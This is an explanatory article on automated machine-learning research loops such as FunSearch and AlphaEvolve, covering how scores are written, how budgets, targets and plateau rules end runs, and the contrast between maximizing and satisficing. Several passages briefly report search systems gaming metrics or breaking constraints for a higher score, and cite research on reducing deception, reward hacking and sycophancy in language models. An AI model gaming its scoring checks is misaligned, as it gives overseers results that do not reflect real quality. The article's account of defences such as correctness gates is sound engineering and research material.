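# What automated machine-learning research systems maximize, and when they stop

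## How an automated research loop works

An automated research system is software that improves a program by repeatedly changing it and measuring the results. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes a changed version of the program. A separate program, the evaluator, runs the new version and returns a score. The system stores the version and its score, then prompts the model for another change, usually to a version that scored well. Engineers and scientists use these systems to look for new mathematical constructions, speed up code for graphics processors, and train better machine-learning models. Some systems also carry a project from a first idea to a finished paper.

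The method suits problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. Nobody may know the densest way to pack a set of circles into a square, yet a computer can measure any proposed packing almost instantly. Language models also make plenty of confident mistakes. An evaluator that actually runs the code filters these out, so a model that is usually wrong can still be useful if it gets enough attempts. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built FunSearch on this reasoning, and most later systems follow its pattern:

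1. Choose a parent from the stored programs, favouring those with high scores, and often a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt and have the language model propose a change.
3. Apply the change to the parent, which gives a new candidate.
4. Run the evaluator on the candidate.
5. Store the candidate with its score and return to step 1.

A run is one execution of this loop from start to end. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) divides the work among three roles: a search algorithm that picks which past candidates the model sees, a proposer that writes the next one, and an evaluator. In most systems, people write the search algorithm beforehand and the language model can't change it. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch and its best-known successors by default generate each candidate with a single request to the model, which has no tools for running code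 while it writes. Information from earlier attempts can reach later ones only through the stored programs and their scores.

Most proposals do not lead to the best program. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems, with 100 iterations per run. They traced the best program of each run back through its parents to the starting program. The median chain had six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit in the same run had deleted. This waste is acceptable as long as proposals take little compute and the evaluator is reliable.

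### AlphaEvolve step by step

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the most fully described example of an automated research loop. The user provides a way to score solutions, a starting program and, optionally, settings such as the choice of language model (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

The scoring code is usually a Python function named `evaluate` that runs a candidate and returns one or more named numbers. By convention, larger numbers are better. The function can be short for a mathematical problem. For example, if the goal is to find the largest possible graph (a network of points and links) with a given property, the function calls the candidate to build a graph, checks that the property holds, and returns the graph's size. In other applications, the function trains and tests an entire machine-learning model.

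The user marks the parts of the starting program that AlphaEvolve may change by putting a comment line at the beginning and end of each block. The code inside the markers is the first solution, and it can be crude, such as a one-line function that returns a constant. The code outside them stays fixed and connects the changeable parts to `evaluate`. The user therefore decides what counts as better and which lines can change before the run begins.

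AlphaEvolve then starts the loop by drawing a parent and some inspirations from its database and writing them into a prompt with their scores. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with an accuracy of 0.796, the current version with 0.862, and a request for a new idea to improve the code. In the sample reply, the model suggests a larger network and a different optimizer (the routine that adjusts the network during training). It writes each change as the exact text to find and the text to replace it with, so that AlphaEvolve can apply the edit automatically. The 2025 version used two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied many candidates, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

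Evaluation can take a lot of compute, on the order of 100 compute-hours for one candidate in the heaviest cases. AlphaEvolve therefore offers an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests. A new candidate first runs at small scale, which exposes faulty programs early. It moves on to each harder test only if its results so far are promising enough.

The system stores candidates that pass evaluation in the program database, along with their scores and outputs. The database combines two older techniques to keep the programs varied, because a system that always continued from the single best program would soon be refining only one idea. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into niches by their characteristics and keeps the best in each niche, so a mediocre program of an unusual kind can survive. Island models keep several populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

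On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. That result took 15 successive mutations of the search program.

Novikov and colleagues present the central loop as six lines of pseudocode: sample, build the prompt, generate, apply, evaluate, and store. No line compares the score with a value the user would consider good enough.

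Much of this design comes from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that already had the `evaluate` function, the fixed skeleton, the islands and the prompt made from earlier high scorers. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with three values per coordinate, such that no three points lie on a line. The skeleton added points one at a time in order of priority, and FunSearch evolved only the function that assigned the priorities. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. According to a table in the AlphaEvolve paper, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small model and an evaluation that took at most 20 minutes on one processor.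 AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, drawn from stronger models, and its evaluations can run for hours on many machines. It can also raise several metrics at once, whereas FunSearch raised only one. Like AlphaEvolve, FunSearch does not depend on a set end point. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the user can collect its best programs at any moment while the search continues.

### Other systems with the same loop

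Some systems use a single-agent loop instead of a population of programs. One coding agent (a language model with tools for editing and running code) works on one version of a program at a time. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes the best-known case, autoresearch, as a linear cycle of edit, run, and keep or revert. Kernel optimizers apply the loop to kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. Pelleriti and colleagues note that running time gives a tight signal to search on there. Training-speed optimizers apply the loop to the code that trains a model. Pipelines that write papers add further stages around the loop. AI Scientist-v2, for example, starts from a topic, builds a prototype, tunes it, runs further experiments and writes a full manuscript.

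As models improve, they have begun to take on more than one role in the loop. In AgentDiscover, a coding agent acts as both the proposer and the search algorithm. It queries a database of past attempts, decides which ones to revisit, runs its own experiments and then submits a candidate. The evaluator runs on a separate server that the agent cannot access, so people still control the scoring.

### The task as a formula

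By 2026 several groups had written down in mathematical terms what such a system is supposed to do. The most general statement comes from Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, who reduces the whole enterprise to "maximizing the proxy evaluator under a budget." A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what people want. Akhbari writes *q* for the true quality of a result, which in general nobody can compute, and *e* for the evaluator's score, which a program can. Every course τ that a run might take has a cost κ(τ), in tokens, money, hours or operations. The task is then:

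maximize *e*(τ), subject to κ(τ) ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget. Where there are several scores, a further function combines them into one number. The system returns whatever the highest-scoring course produced. The true quality *q* does not appear in the line at all, and Akhbari treats the distance between *e* and *q* as a separate quantity, one that may grow as the search goes deeper.

Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, give a more concrete version. They define a machine-learning research task as a tuple, an ordered list of ingredients:

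(*W*₀, *m*, *s*₀, *T*)

Here *W*₀ is the initial workspace, which contains instructions, data and the evaluation code; *m* is the metric; *s*₀ is the score of a baseline solution; and *T* is a limit on elapsed time. The search procedure repeats until the elapsed time reaches *T*, then returns the best candidate that passed validation.

The tuple contains a baseline and no target. A baseline says where the search starts and lets people measure how far it got. A target would be a score at which the search counts as finished. The difference shows in their results on a well-known exercise, predicting which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The baseline accuracy was 0.766 and the best human result they list was 0.830. Their system averaged 0.984. Somewhere along the way the search passed the human record, and the procedure had no instruction to do anything about it. (A margin that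 wide on a small and much-studied dataset is also a reason to ask where the score came from.)

Other formulations also do not specify what result would be good enough. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents the problem as a tuple of the starting material, an objective, an evaluator for use during the search and a second evaluator that the search may not use for guidance. The objective specifies what makes one version better than another, for example the direction of a metric. This lets a system rank candidates but not decide whether the best one is good enough. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning code, gives every agent the same reference configuration, its score and a budget. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ask for "a candidate of high fitness within a budget of evaluations"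 but do not define "high" numerically.

Akhbari's vocabulary includes a stopping policy, which ends a run when, for example, the budget is exhausted or the score has stalled. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system for aerospace control problems in which the language model decides at every turn whether to run another experiment or stop. But stopping gets little attention as a design question. Of the ten systems Akhbari maps, only one, an open-source agent called ml-intern, makes its stopping policy a deliberate feature.

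According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the commercial service produces new generations of solutions until it finds one that "meets the overall performance targets required for the use case." A target suits a business customer, who needs a certain speed or cost and can stop paying once the software delivers it. The published research loop has no step that checks for a target, though a user can watch the score and end the run when it is high enough.

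### Maximizing and satisficing

To maximize is to look for the highest-scoring option among all those available. The economist Herbert Simon contrasted this with what he called satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes a decision maker who must search for options and has an aspiration, an idea of how good an option ought to be. The decision maker takes the first option that meets the aspiration and stops searching. For example, a house seller who satisfices sets a price and accepts the first offer that reaches it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, date the idea to 1955.

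Simon preferred this picture because a person with an aspiration level doesn't need to estimate the costs and returns of further search. Economists could rescue maximization by including the cost of searching, so that people keep looking until another look costs more than it is likely to gain. Simon replied that people would then have to estimate those costs and returns in situations already too complicated for them.

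An automated research system that has only a budget is still a maximizer. The budget limits the resources its search may use, and when they run out, the system returns the best candidate it has found, however poor. A satisficing system instead stops when a candidate meets a target, which the first candidate might do. The two can look alike from outside because both searches end before anyone has found the best possible option.

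Simon's aspirations also move, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce. Juneja and colleagues use a similar moving standard in one version of their system, which trains the model during the search. A proposal earns the full reward only if its score reaches the 70th percentile of all the scores so far, so the threshold rises as the results improve. The search continues after a proposal reaches the threshold, whereas in Simon's account it would end.

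Simon observed that people can satisfice in two ways, by finding a satisfactory solution for a realistic picture of the world or by finding the optimal solution for a simplified one. A proxy score is one such simplification. Someone who sets a loop to maximize it overnight and uses whatever it has found by morning may be satisficing in the second way, although the loop maximizes. Whether a research system "satisfices" therefore depends on whether the term is applied to the software or to the people who run it.

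### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers often call this kind of work open-ended, and they use the word for two different things.

The benchmark *FrontierCS* (2025) defines an open-ended problem as one whose best solution is unknown in practice, but whose solutions a program can score and compare. Packing shapes densely is a typical case. The goal is fixed, and the score can keep rising, though many such scores have a ceiling, such as a completely filled container or an accuracy of 1. The search is open-ended because nobody has set a score below that ceiling at which the goal counts as met.

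The other meaning comes from the study of evolution and artificial life. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it in terms of an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, any given artifact will be followed by one that is harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the history makes each future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable, and the definition includes no score to maximize. A television showing static isn't novel in this sense, because a viewer soon learns all there is to know about static. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because the channels already seen don't help the viewer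 predict the next one.

Some researchers deliberately drop the objective. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of an agent in a maze that receives a signal of how close it is to the exit. An agent that always moves closer gets stuck at the first bend that leads away from the exit. Novelty search rewards behaviour the system has not shown before, so it can get around the bend without information about where the exit is.

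The two meanings of "open-ended" can apply to the same software. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from, although its self-play training rewarded only winning. They also list FunSearch's mathematical discoveries among the achievements of open-ended systems. AlphaEvolve also borrows from the novelty tradition through MAP-Elites, which grew out of attempts to combine novelty with performance. AlphaEvolve keeps unusual programs in its database because they may lead to higher scores later.

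## Writing the score that the system will maximize

Before a run can start, someone has to express the goal, such as faster code or a denser packing, as a number that a program can compute. Google Cloud, which sells AlphaEvolve as a service, publishes detailed rules for writing this score. Each rule has a practical reason, and together they favour a score that can always go higher. They leave the criterion for a good enough result to other parts of the setup.

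### A number that rises with quality

AlphaEvolve only maximizes scores, so a user who wants to reduce a quantity, such as latency (the time a program takes to respond), puts a minus sign in front of it. A program with a latency of 80 milliseconds then scores −80, which is higher than the −120 of a program with a latency of 120 milliseconds. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* also requires scores to be monotonic, which means that a better candidate must always get a higher score. In Akhbari's notation, *e* (the score) must rise with *q* (the true quality). The person writing the score can test this only on pairs of candidates where the better one is obvious.

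According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, the evaluator must compute the score automatically and give the same candidate the same score every time. Neither a person nor the language model may assign the score during the run. If the goal is a matter of taste, an expert can pick the better output from each of a set of pairs before the run. A statistical model fitted to those choices then computes the score.

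In that guide's title, "target" means the number that AlphaEvolve maximizes, not a value that would complete the search. The three questions users are supposed to answer before writing any code cover what the number represents, how the system computes it, and where the computation runs, but not how high the number needs to be.

Scores should be continuous if possible. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* warns that pass-or-fail scores provide too little information to guide the search. Suppose a program takes 200 milliseconds, and the evaluator returns 1 for anything under 50 milliseconds and 0 for everything else. A change that cuts the time to 120 milliseconds scores 0, the same as a change that makes the program slower. AlphaEvolve uses scores to choose which programs to build on, so when most candidates tie, it has no basis for favoring the faster one.

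Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, one of which concerns arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They scored each arrangement by the distances between the cylinders, with smaller gaps scoring better, rather than by the obvious measure, the number of cylinders that touch. This made the search faster and more successful. They report this advantage for some of their problems, not all.

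The language model's prompt also includes the scores. If a strong candidate scores 0.0000001 and a weak one 0.00000001, the model may not detect the tenfold difference. Google Cloud therefore advises rescaling scores to a range that people can read easily, such as 0 to 100.

### Breaking ties without changing the goal

Some goals come in whole numbers. A program that plays a game wins a certain number of matches in a tournament, and many candidates will win the same number. Google Cloud's remedy is to add a second, finer measure:

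score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible)

The weight *w* must be below 1. Candidate A has won 7 matches with 30% of the possible points, and candidate B has won 6 with 95%. A is better because the aim is to win matches.

| Weight *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 + 0.15 = 7.15 | 6 + 0.475 = 6.475 | A |
| 2 | 7 + 0.60 = 7.60 | 6 + 1.90 = 7.90 | B |

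With the larger weight, the search would build on a program that collects points but loses matches. The order of these two candidates flips at a weight of about 1.54, so a weight of 1.2 would still rank them correctly, but it could misrank another pair. The share of points never exceeds 1, so any weight below 1 keeps the second term smaller than a single win for any candidate.

Novikov and colleagues used a finer measure of this kind in their search for faster matrix multiplication. The main result is the number of multiplications an algorithm needs, which is always a whole number. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for such algorithms, and the evaluator ran each program with several random seeds. It recorded the lowest count reached and the fraction of seeds that reached it. Two programs that both reach 49 multiplications tie on the first measure, but one that does so with half its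 seeds is more promising to evolve further than one that does so with one seed in fifty.

### Where to put a target

A user who knows what would be good enough might try to write it into the score. The simplest way is a cap:

capped score = min(score, target)

If a user needs a latency of 50 milliseconds and the score is minus the latency, the cap is −50. A program at 80 milliseconds still scores −80, but programs at 50, 30 and 10 milliseconds all score −50. Once several candidates have reached the target, the score can no longer guide the search among them, just as with a pass-or-fail score.

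The user may not mind, since all of these programs are fast enough. But a cap doesn't end the run, so the system keeps generating and testing candidates until the budget is gone, even though none of them can improve on the best score. A stopping rule avoids this waste. The score stays at minus the latency, a separate line of code compares each new score with −50, and the run ends when a score reaches that target. The user can also change the target during the run without rescoring earlier candidates.

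A cap is more useful when the score has several parts. If the score gives no extra credit for running times below 50 milliseconds, a search that has reached that speed can raise the total only by improving something else, such as accuracy. Without the cap, it might keep giving up accuracy for speed that nobody needs.

According to its API reference, AlphaEvolve's commercial version has settings that limit the number of candidates and the time a run takes, but none that ends the run at a target score. A customer who wants to stop at a target apparently has to compare the scores with it themselves. This is easy enough, because the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines and the customer's code receives every score first.

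Fixed thresholds can also work less well than moving ones in systems that train the language model during the search. Juneja and colleagues compared four ways of rewarding the model on three tasks: recognizing pictures of clothes and playing two strategy games. They normalized the results so that 0 was the baseline and 1 the best human result. Giving the full reward at or above a fixed score of 0.80 led to an average result of 0.294. Rewarding any improvement on the baseline led to 0.210, and rewarding only new records led to 0.290. A moving threshold, set at the 70th percentile of earlier scores, led to 1.033.

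The reported figures suggest that 0.80 worked badly because a single threshold was too easy for one task and too hard for another. They imply a baseline of about 0.85 on the clothing task, so if the threshold applied to the raw score, the starting solution already met it. In one of the games, no version averaged more than 0.25, far below the threshold. The winning version's advantage may not come from the threshold alone, because that version also changed the smaller rewards and penalties for weaker proposals.

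A target can also go into the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that satisfy a condition about lines. In a plane with *q*² points, the best known sets leave out roughly *q*^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q*, which is far fewer when *q* is large. When the researchers reran the experiment and told it that the better size was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2), and it eventually matched the known size. The target changed what the model tried, but the score was still the size of the set, so any further reduction would have improved it.

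### Several metrics at once

Most engineering goals involve more than one quantity. A user may want an accurate program that is also fast and needs little memory. Google Cloud recommends starting with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × accuracy − *w*₂ × latency − *w*₃ × memory

The weights determine how much accuracy the search may give up to save a millisecond of latency. The units also matter, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, while latency might be 120 milliseconds. If the user subtracts latency from accuracy, raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to the score, while saving one millisecond adds 1. Accuracy would then have almost no effect on the search. One solution is to divide each quantity by its value in the starting program, so that all of them begin at 1. Google Cloud prefers sums to ratios such as accuracy divided by latency, because a small change in the denominator can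 cause a large change in the ratio.

The evaluator can also return the metrics separately. AlphaEvolve then keeps the best program for each metric and tracks the Pareto front. A program is on the front if no other program is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Suppose three programs have accuracies of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 and latencies of 120, 40 and 60 milliseconds. The third drops out because the second is both more accurate and faster. The first two stay on the front, and the user can see both before deciding whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra latency.

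This works only with a few metrics. Google Cloud recommends at most three to five. With more metrics, any given program is more likely to do well on one of them, and eventually almost every program is on the front. The search then spends most of its time on parents that are good at something trivial, as Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* explains.

The evidence is mixed on whether separate metrics help. Novikov and colleagues found that adding metrics often improved the result even on the one metric they cared about. They suspect that programs that excel in different ways give the language model a wider range of ideas. Google Cloud describes a case with five benchmarks (standard tests) in which separate scores led to overfitting. The programs did well on some of those tests, but a search on the total score produced programs that did better on new ones. The two findings are compatible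 because the first is about the score during the search and the second is about performance on tests outside it.

How the metrics are combined also determines whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small language models. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the score was their geometric mean (for three numbers, the cube root of their product). A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two of three benchmarks and made no progress on the third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. A method that closed half the gap on all three would get 0.5 on both measures, so it would rank higher under the geometric mean.

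This rule causes a problem early in the search, because a method that improves two of the three benchmarks gets the same score as a method that does nothing. Google Cloud warns about this kind of tie. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reduced the problem by also showing the agents their result on each benchmark.

### Constraints and correctness gates

Some requirements should not be traded off against others. A sorting program that returns the wrong order is useless, however fast it runs. Google Cloud therefore recommends a correctness gate, in which the evaluator tests each candidate for correctness and gives any that fails a failure score, regardless of how fast it is or how few resources it uses. Google Cloud calls this the main defence against metric gaming.

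The systems apply gates in different ways. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 0 to any candidate that fails its validity checks. Valid candidates earn positive rewards, such as 1 divided by the running time, so they always score higher than invalid ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner use a gate to protect a model's general abilities, which they measure with three further benchmarks. A training method fails, whatever its safety score, if the 95% confidence interval of the trained model's result on any of these benchmarks lies entirely below the original model's interval. They compare intervals to allow for noise, so a small drop that could be chance is acceptable.

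Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* is not fully consistent in its advice on gates. It divides the tests into three tiers: whether the code runs and is safe to run, whether it is correct and respects the constraints, and how well it performs. Code that fails the first tier gets a score such as −10,000, but in the second tier a program that passes four of five tests should get partial credit of 0.8, because it is closer to correct than one that passes none. The page also recommends treating even hard constraints as penalties that shrink as a candidate gets closer to meeting them.

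A strict gate stops a fast but wrong program from winning. Partial credit helps at the beginning, when there may be no correct candidates and a strict gate would score them all the same. A user can have both benefits by scoring incorrect and correct programs in separate ranges. Incorrect programs score between 0 and 1 according to the tests they pass, and correct programs score 1 plus a positive amount for speed. A wrong program can then never outscore a correct one, for the same reason that points can't outweigh a win when *w* is below 1. If the user subtracts a penalty instead, it has to be large enough. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that the search may otherwise reach a higher score by breaking the constraint.

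A constraint can also put "good enough" into the score. In the programming contests that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, a program has to finish within 2 seconds and use no more than 1,024 megabytes of memory. A program that takes 0.5 seconds gets no extra credit for speed over one that takes 1.9. The search therefore satisfices on time and memory and maximizes the contest score. Someone with a firm target for one quantity can likewise make it a constraint and maximize another. Google Cloud suggests repeating the run with the constraint at several levels, which traces out the Pareto front point by point.

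The choices made in setting up a run affect what its result means. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, lists test cases, penalties, tie-breakers and stopping criteria among the things that the meaning of its result depends on. Two runs with the same stated goal but different penalties are solving slightly different problems.

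### Scores with and without a ceiling

A score with a ceiling, such as accuracy, shows how much room is left. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built their whole scale on this. For each benchmark they compute

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1, the highest score the benchmark allows. A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. Their best methods closed 96% of it for reward hacking and 26% for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The numbers make it plain that the second problem has far more left to solve. Even so, the ceiling is not the end point of the search. Each agent works until it has used 48 hours or its performance stops improving.

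An earlier Anthropic project used a related measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with guidance only from a weaker one, a stand-in for people who supervise an AI more capable than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

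A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem unusually suitable for automation because it has a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

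Unlike accuracy, PGR can exceed 1. A score of 1 means matching the measured performance of another model, so a new method that outperforms that model scores higher. People treat 1 as a ceiling because they expect models to learn best from correct answers.

A score can have a maximum of 1 without limiting how far the results can improve. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machine-learning tasks that rescales each result between the worst and the best found so far. If results range from 0.60 to 0.80, the candidate at 0.80 scores 1. When the search finds a candidate at 0.90, that candidate scores 1 and the previous best drops to 0.67. The best candidate always scores 1, so its score doesn't show how good it is. The system then adjusts the score for running time, so the faster of two equally accurate programs scores higher.

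Many scores in mathematics and engineering have a limit that nobody knows. For example, the shortest possible running time for a program is usually unknown. Mathematicians have narrowed down the limit for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about splitting whole numbers into two groups. They want the lowest upper bound on a certain constant, which they have proved is greater than 0.379005. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues lowered it to 0.380876. The second improvement is 16 times as large as the first, but it closed only about 2.5% of the remaining gap to the lower bound.

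Circle packing gives a weaker hint. The task is to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The later version of AlphaEvolve and two other systems all reached 2.635983, which suggests that the packing may be optimal. A system that has only the score can't detect this, so it would keep looking.

### The best result or the average result

A candidate often produces many results, and the evaluator has to combine them into one score. Georgiev and colleagues did this in two ways. In search mode, each candidate is a program that looks for a mathematical object within a fixed time, and its score is that of the best object it finds. In generalizer mode, the program has to solve the problem for many sizes, and its score is the average across those sizes. Search mode is good at setting records for one size, but the programs are often hard to interpret. Generalizer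 mode is harder, but it sometimes reveals a pattern that holds for every size. It led to their new constructions of Nikodym sets.

The same choice arises when the language model itself learns during the search. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward over many attempts, which makes sense for a model that people will use repeatedly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that discovery is different because a researcher needs only one excellent solution, so the model can fail on most attempts as long as one beats the best known result.

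Their system, TTT-Discover, continues to train a language model on the single problem it is trying to solve. In place of the average reward, it maximizes what they call an entropic objective. For a given starting solution this is

*J* = log E[exp(*βR*)]

where *R* is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over the model's attempts, and *β* is a positive number that sets how strongly high rewards count. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the same objective with a factor of 1/*β* in front, which makes its two extremes easy to see. As *β* approaches 0, it becomes the average reward. As *β* grows without limit, it becomes the highest reward.

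Suppose a cautious model scores 0.6 on every attempt, and a bold one scores 1 on a tenth of its attempts and 0 on the rest. Their average scores are 0.6 and 0.1, so ordinary training would favour the cautious model. With the factor of 1/*β*, the cautious model's value is 0.6 for every *β*. The bold model's value is 0.16 when *β* is 1 and 0.77 when *β* is 10, so at the higher setting the objective favours the bold model, the only one that ever produces a perfect solution.

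A large *β* early in training makes the process unstable because a few lucky attempts dominate it, while a small *β* later gives the model almost no signal because the improvements are tiny by then. TTT-Discover therefore sets *β* separately for each starting solution. It raises *β* until the weights on the attempts are a fixed distance from equal weighting, the same distance that would result from dropping half of the attempts and weighting the rest equally.

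When the system chooses which earlier solution to build on, it also rates each one by the best result that has come from it, not by the average, and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these choices on a competition to write fast code for a graphics processor, in which the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. With the same number of attempts each time, the full system got the time down to 1,203. It reached 1,484 with a constant *β* and 1,986 with the average reward, only slightly better than the 2,061 it reached with no training. Reusing earlier solutions mattered even more, because when every attempt had to start from scratch, the entropic objective's best time was 5,274. This was one task, and the researchers note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

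They also formally define a discovery as a solution whose reward is higher than that of the best known one. The definition sets no margin above the existing record that counts as enough, and a larger margin makes the discovery more significant.

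## Setting the limits that end a run

If a score can always go higher, something else has to end the run. In most systems, that is a budget. Fewer systems can stop when the score reaches a target or plateaus, and users often have to turn these rules on themselves.

### AlphaEvolve's limits on candidates and time

A customer who starts AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud can limit the number of candidates and the duration of the run. The run ends when it reaches either limit. As of November 2026, the defaults are 100 candidates and 24 hours, and the highest allowed values are 100,000 candidates and 7 days. The service works on one candidate at a time unless the customer allows more, up to 30.

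These settings affect one another. At the defaults, a run has 14.4 minutes for each candidate, including the time the language model takes to write it. If each candidate takes an hour, the run ends after about 24 candidates, not 100. At the highest settings, with 30 candidates in progress at once, each can take about three minutes. A run with a slower evaluator will reach its time limit before it reaches 100,000 candidates.

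None of these settings refers to the score. In Google Cloud's reference, a completed run is one that has "successfully fulfilled its max_programs target allocation" or reached its limit on generations. The target is a number of candidates, so a run that uses them all without improving on the starting program still counts as completed. The status "failed" is for technical faults, such as invalid credentials or a corrupted data store.

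The customer can also pause a run by hand, and the service pauses it after 5 hours of inactivity in the US and EU regions or 2 hours in the global region. The customer can shorten this period but not extend it, because the service ignores longer values without reporting an error. As a makeshift way to stop at a target, the customer can have their code stop collecting candidates once a score is high enough, and the idle run should then pause. The customer could resume it later to look for a better candidate.

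Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with a budget of about 100 candidates and allowing thousands for hard problems. If the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 candidates, it advises pausing the run and revising the problem description or the penalties in the score. The guide doesn't explain this figure, and a run with the default budget ends long before reaching it. The guide treats a lack of progress as a sign that the setup is wrong, without addressing the possibility that the search has already found the best available solution. It also tells users to collect the best program after the search has converged, but leaves them to judge when that has happened.

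### How the choice of limit changes the result

A budget, a target and a plateau rule can end the same run at very different points. Suppose AlphaEvolve is speeding up a program that takes 200 milliseconds, and the user needs it to take no more than 50. The best time so far improves at five candidates:

- candidate 12: 140 milliseconds
- candidate 30: 95 milliseconds
- candidate 41: 80 milliseconds
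- candidate 74: 48 milliseconds
- candidate 91: 45 milliseconds

With a budget of 100 candidates, the run produces a program that takes 45 milliseconds. With a target of 50 milliseconds, the run ends at candidate 74 with a program that takes 48 milliseconds, leaving about a quarter of the budget unused. A plateau rule ends the run after 25 candidates in a row without improvement, which happens at candidate 66. The best program at that point takes 80 milliseconds, which is too slow.

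The plateau rule is sensitive to the number of failures it allows, often called its patience. With a patience of 32, the run would have ended at candidate 73, one candidate before the program the user needed. A patience of 33 would have let it continue, but nobody could have known that in advance.

A target needs a budget beside it because the run may never reach the target. If the user had asked for 40 milliseconds, no candidate in this run would have met the target, and without another limit the run would have continued indefinitely. If the user sets all three limits and the run ends at the first one it reaches, the plateau rule with a patience of 25 ends it at candidate 66, and the target has no effect.

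### AgentGA's plateau rule

The system in *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) combines a budget with a plateau rule. It competes in Kaggle contests to build models that make predictions from tables of data. It keeps three solutions at a time. In each iteration it starts three new agents, most of which receive a copy of the files behind an earlier solution. Each agent runs a few experiments, and its best result replaces the earlier solution if it scores higher. The search ends after 20 iterations, or after 3 in a row without an improvement in the best score. Any improvement, however small, restarts the second count.

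In tests on 16 contests, 11 runs reached the limit of 20 iterations. The plateau rule ended the other 5, after about 10 iterations on average. So most runs were still finding improvements when they reached the limit.

The same rule ends runs much sooner when improvements are rarer. Tan and colleagues also tested a version in which every agent started from scratch, without copied files. From the second iteration on, the best score improved in 15.5% of that version's iterations, compared with 75.0% for AgentGA. If improvements came at random at these rates, the chance that the next three iterations would all fail to improve the score would be about 60% for the from-scratch version and 2% for AgentGA. In the actual runs, the rule would have ended the typical from-scratch run after 6 iterations.

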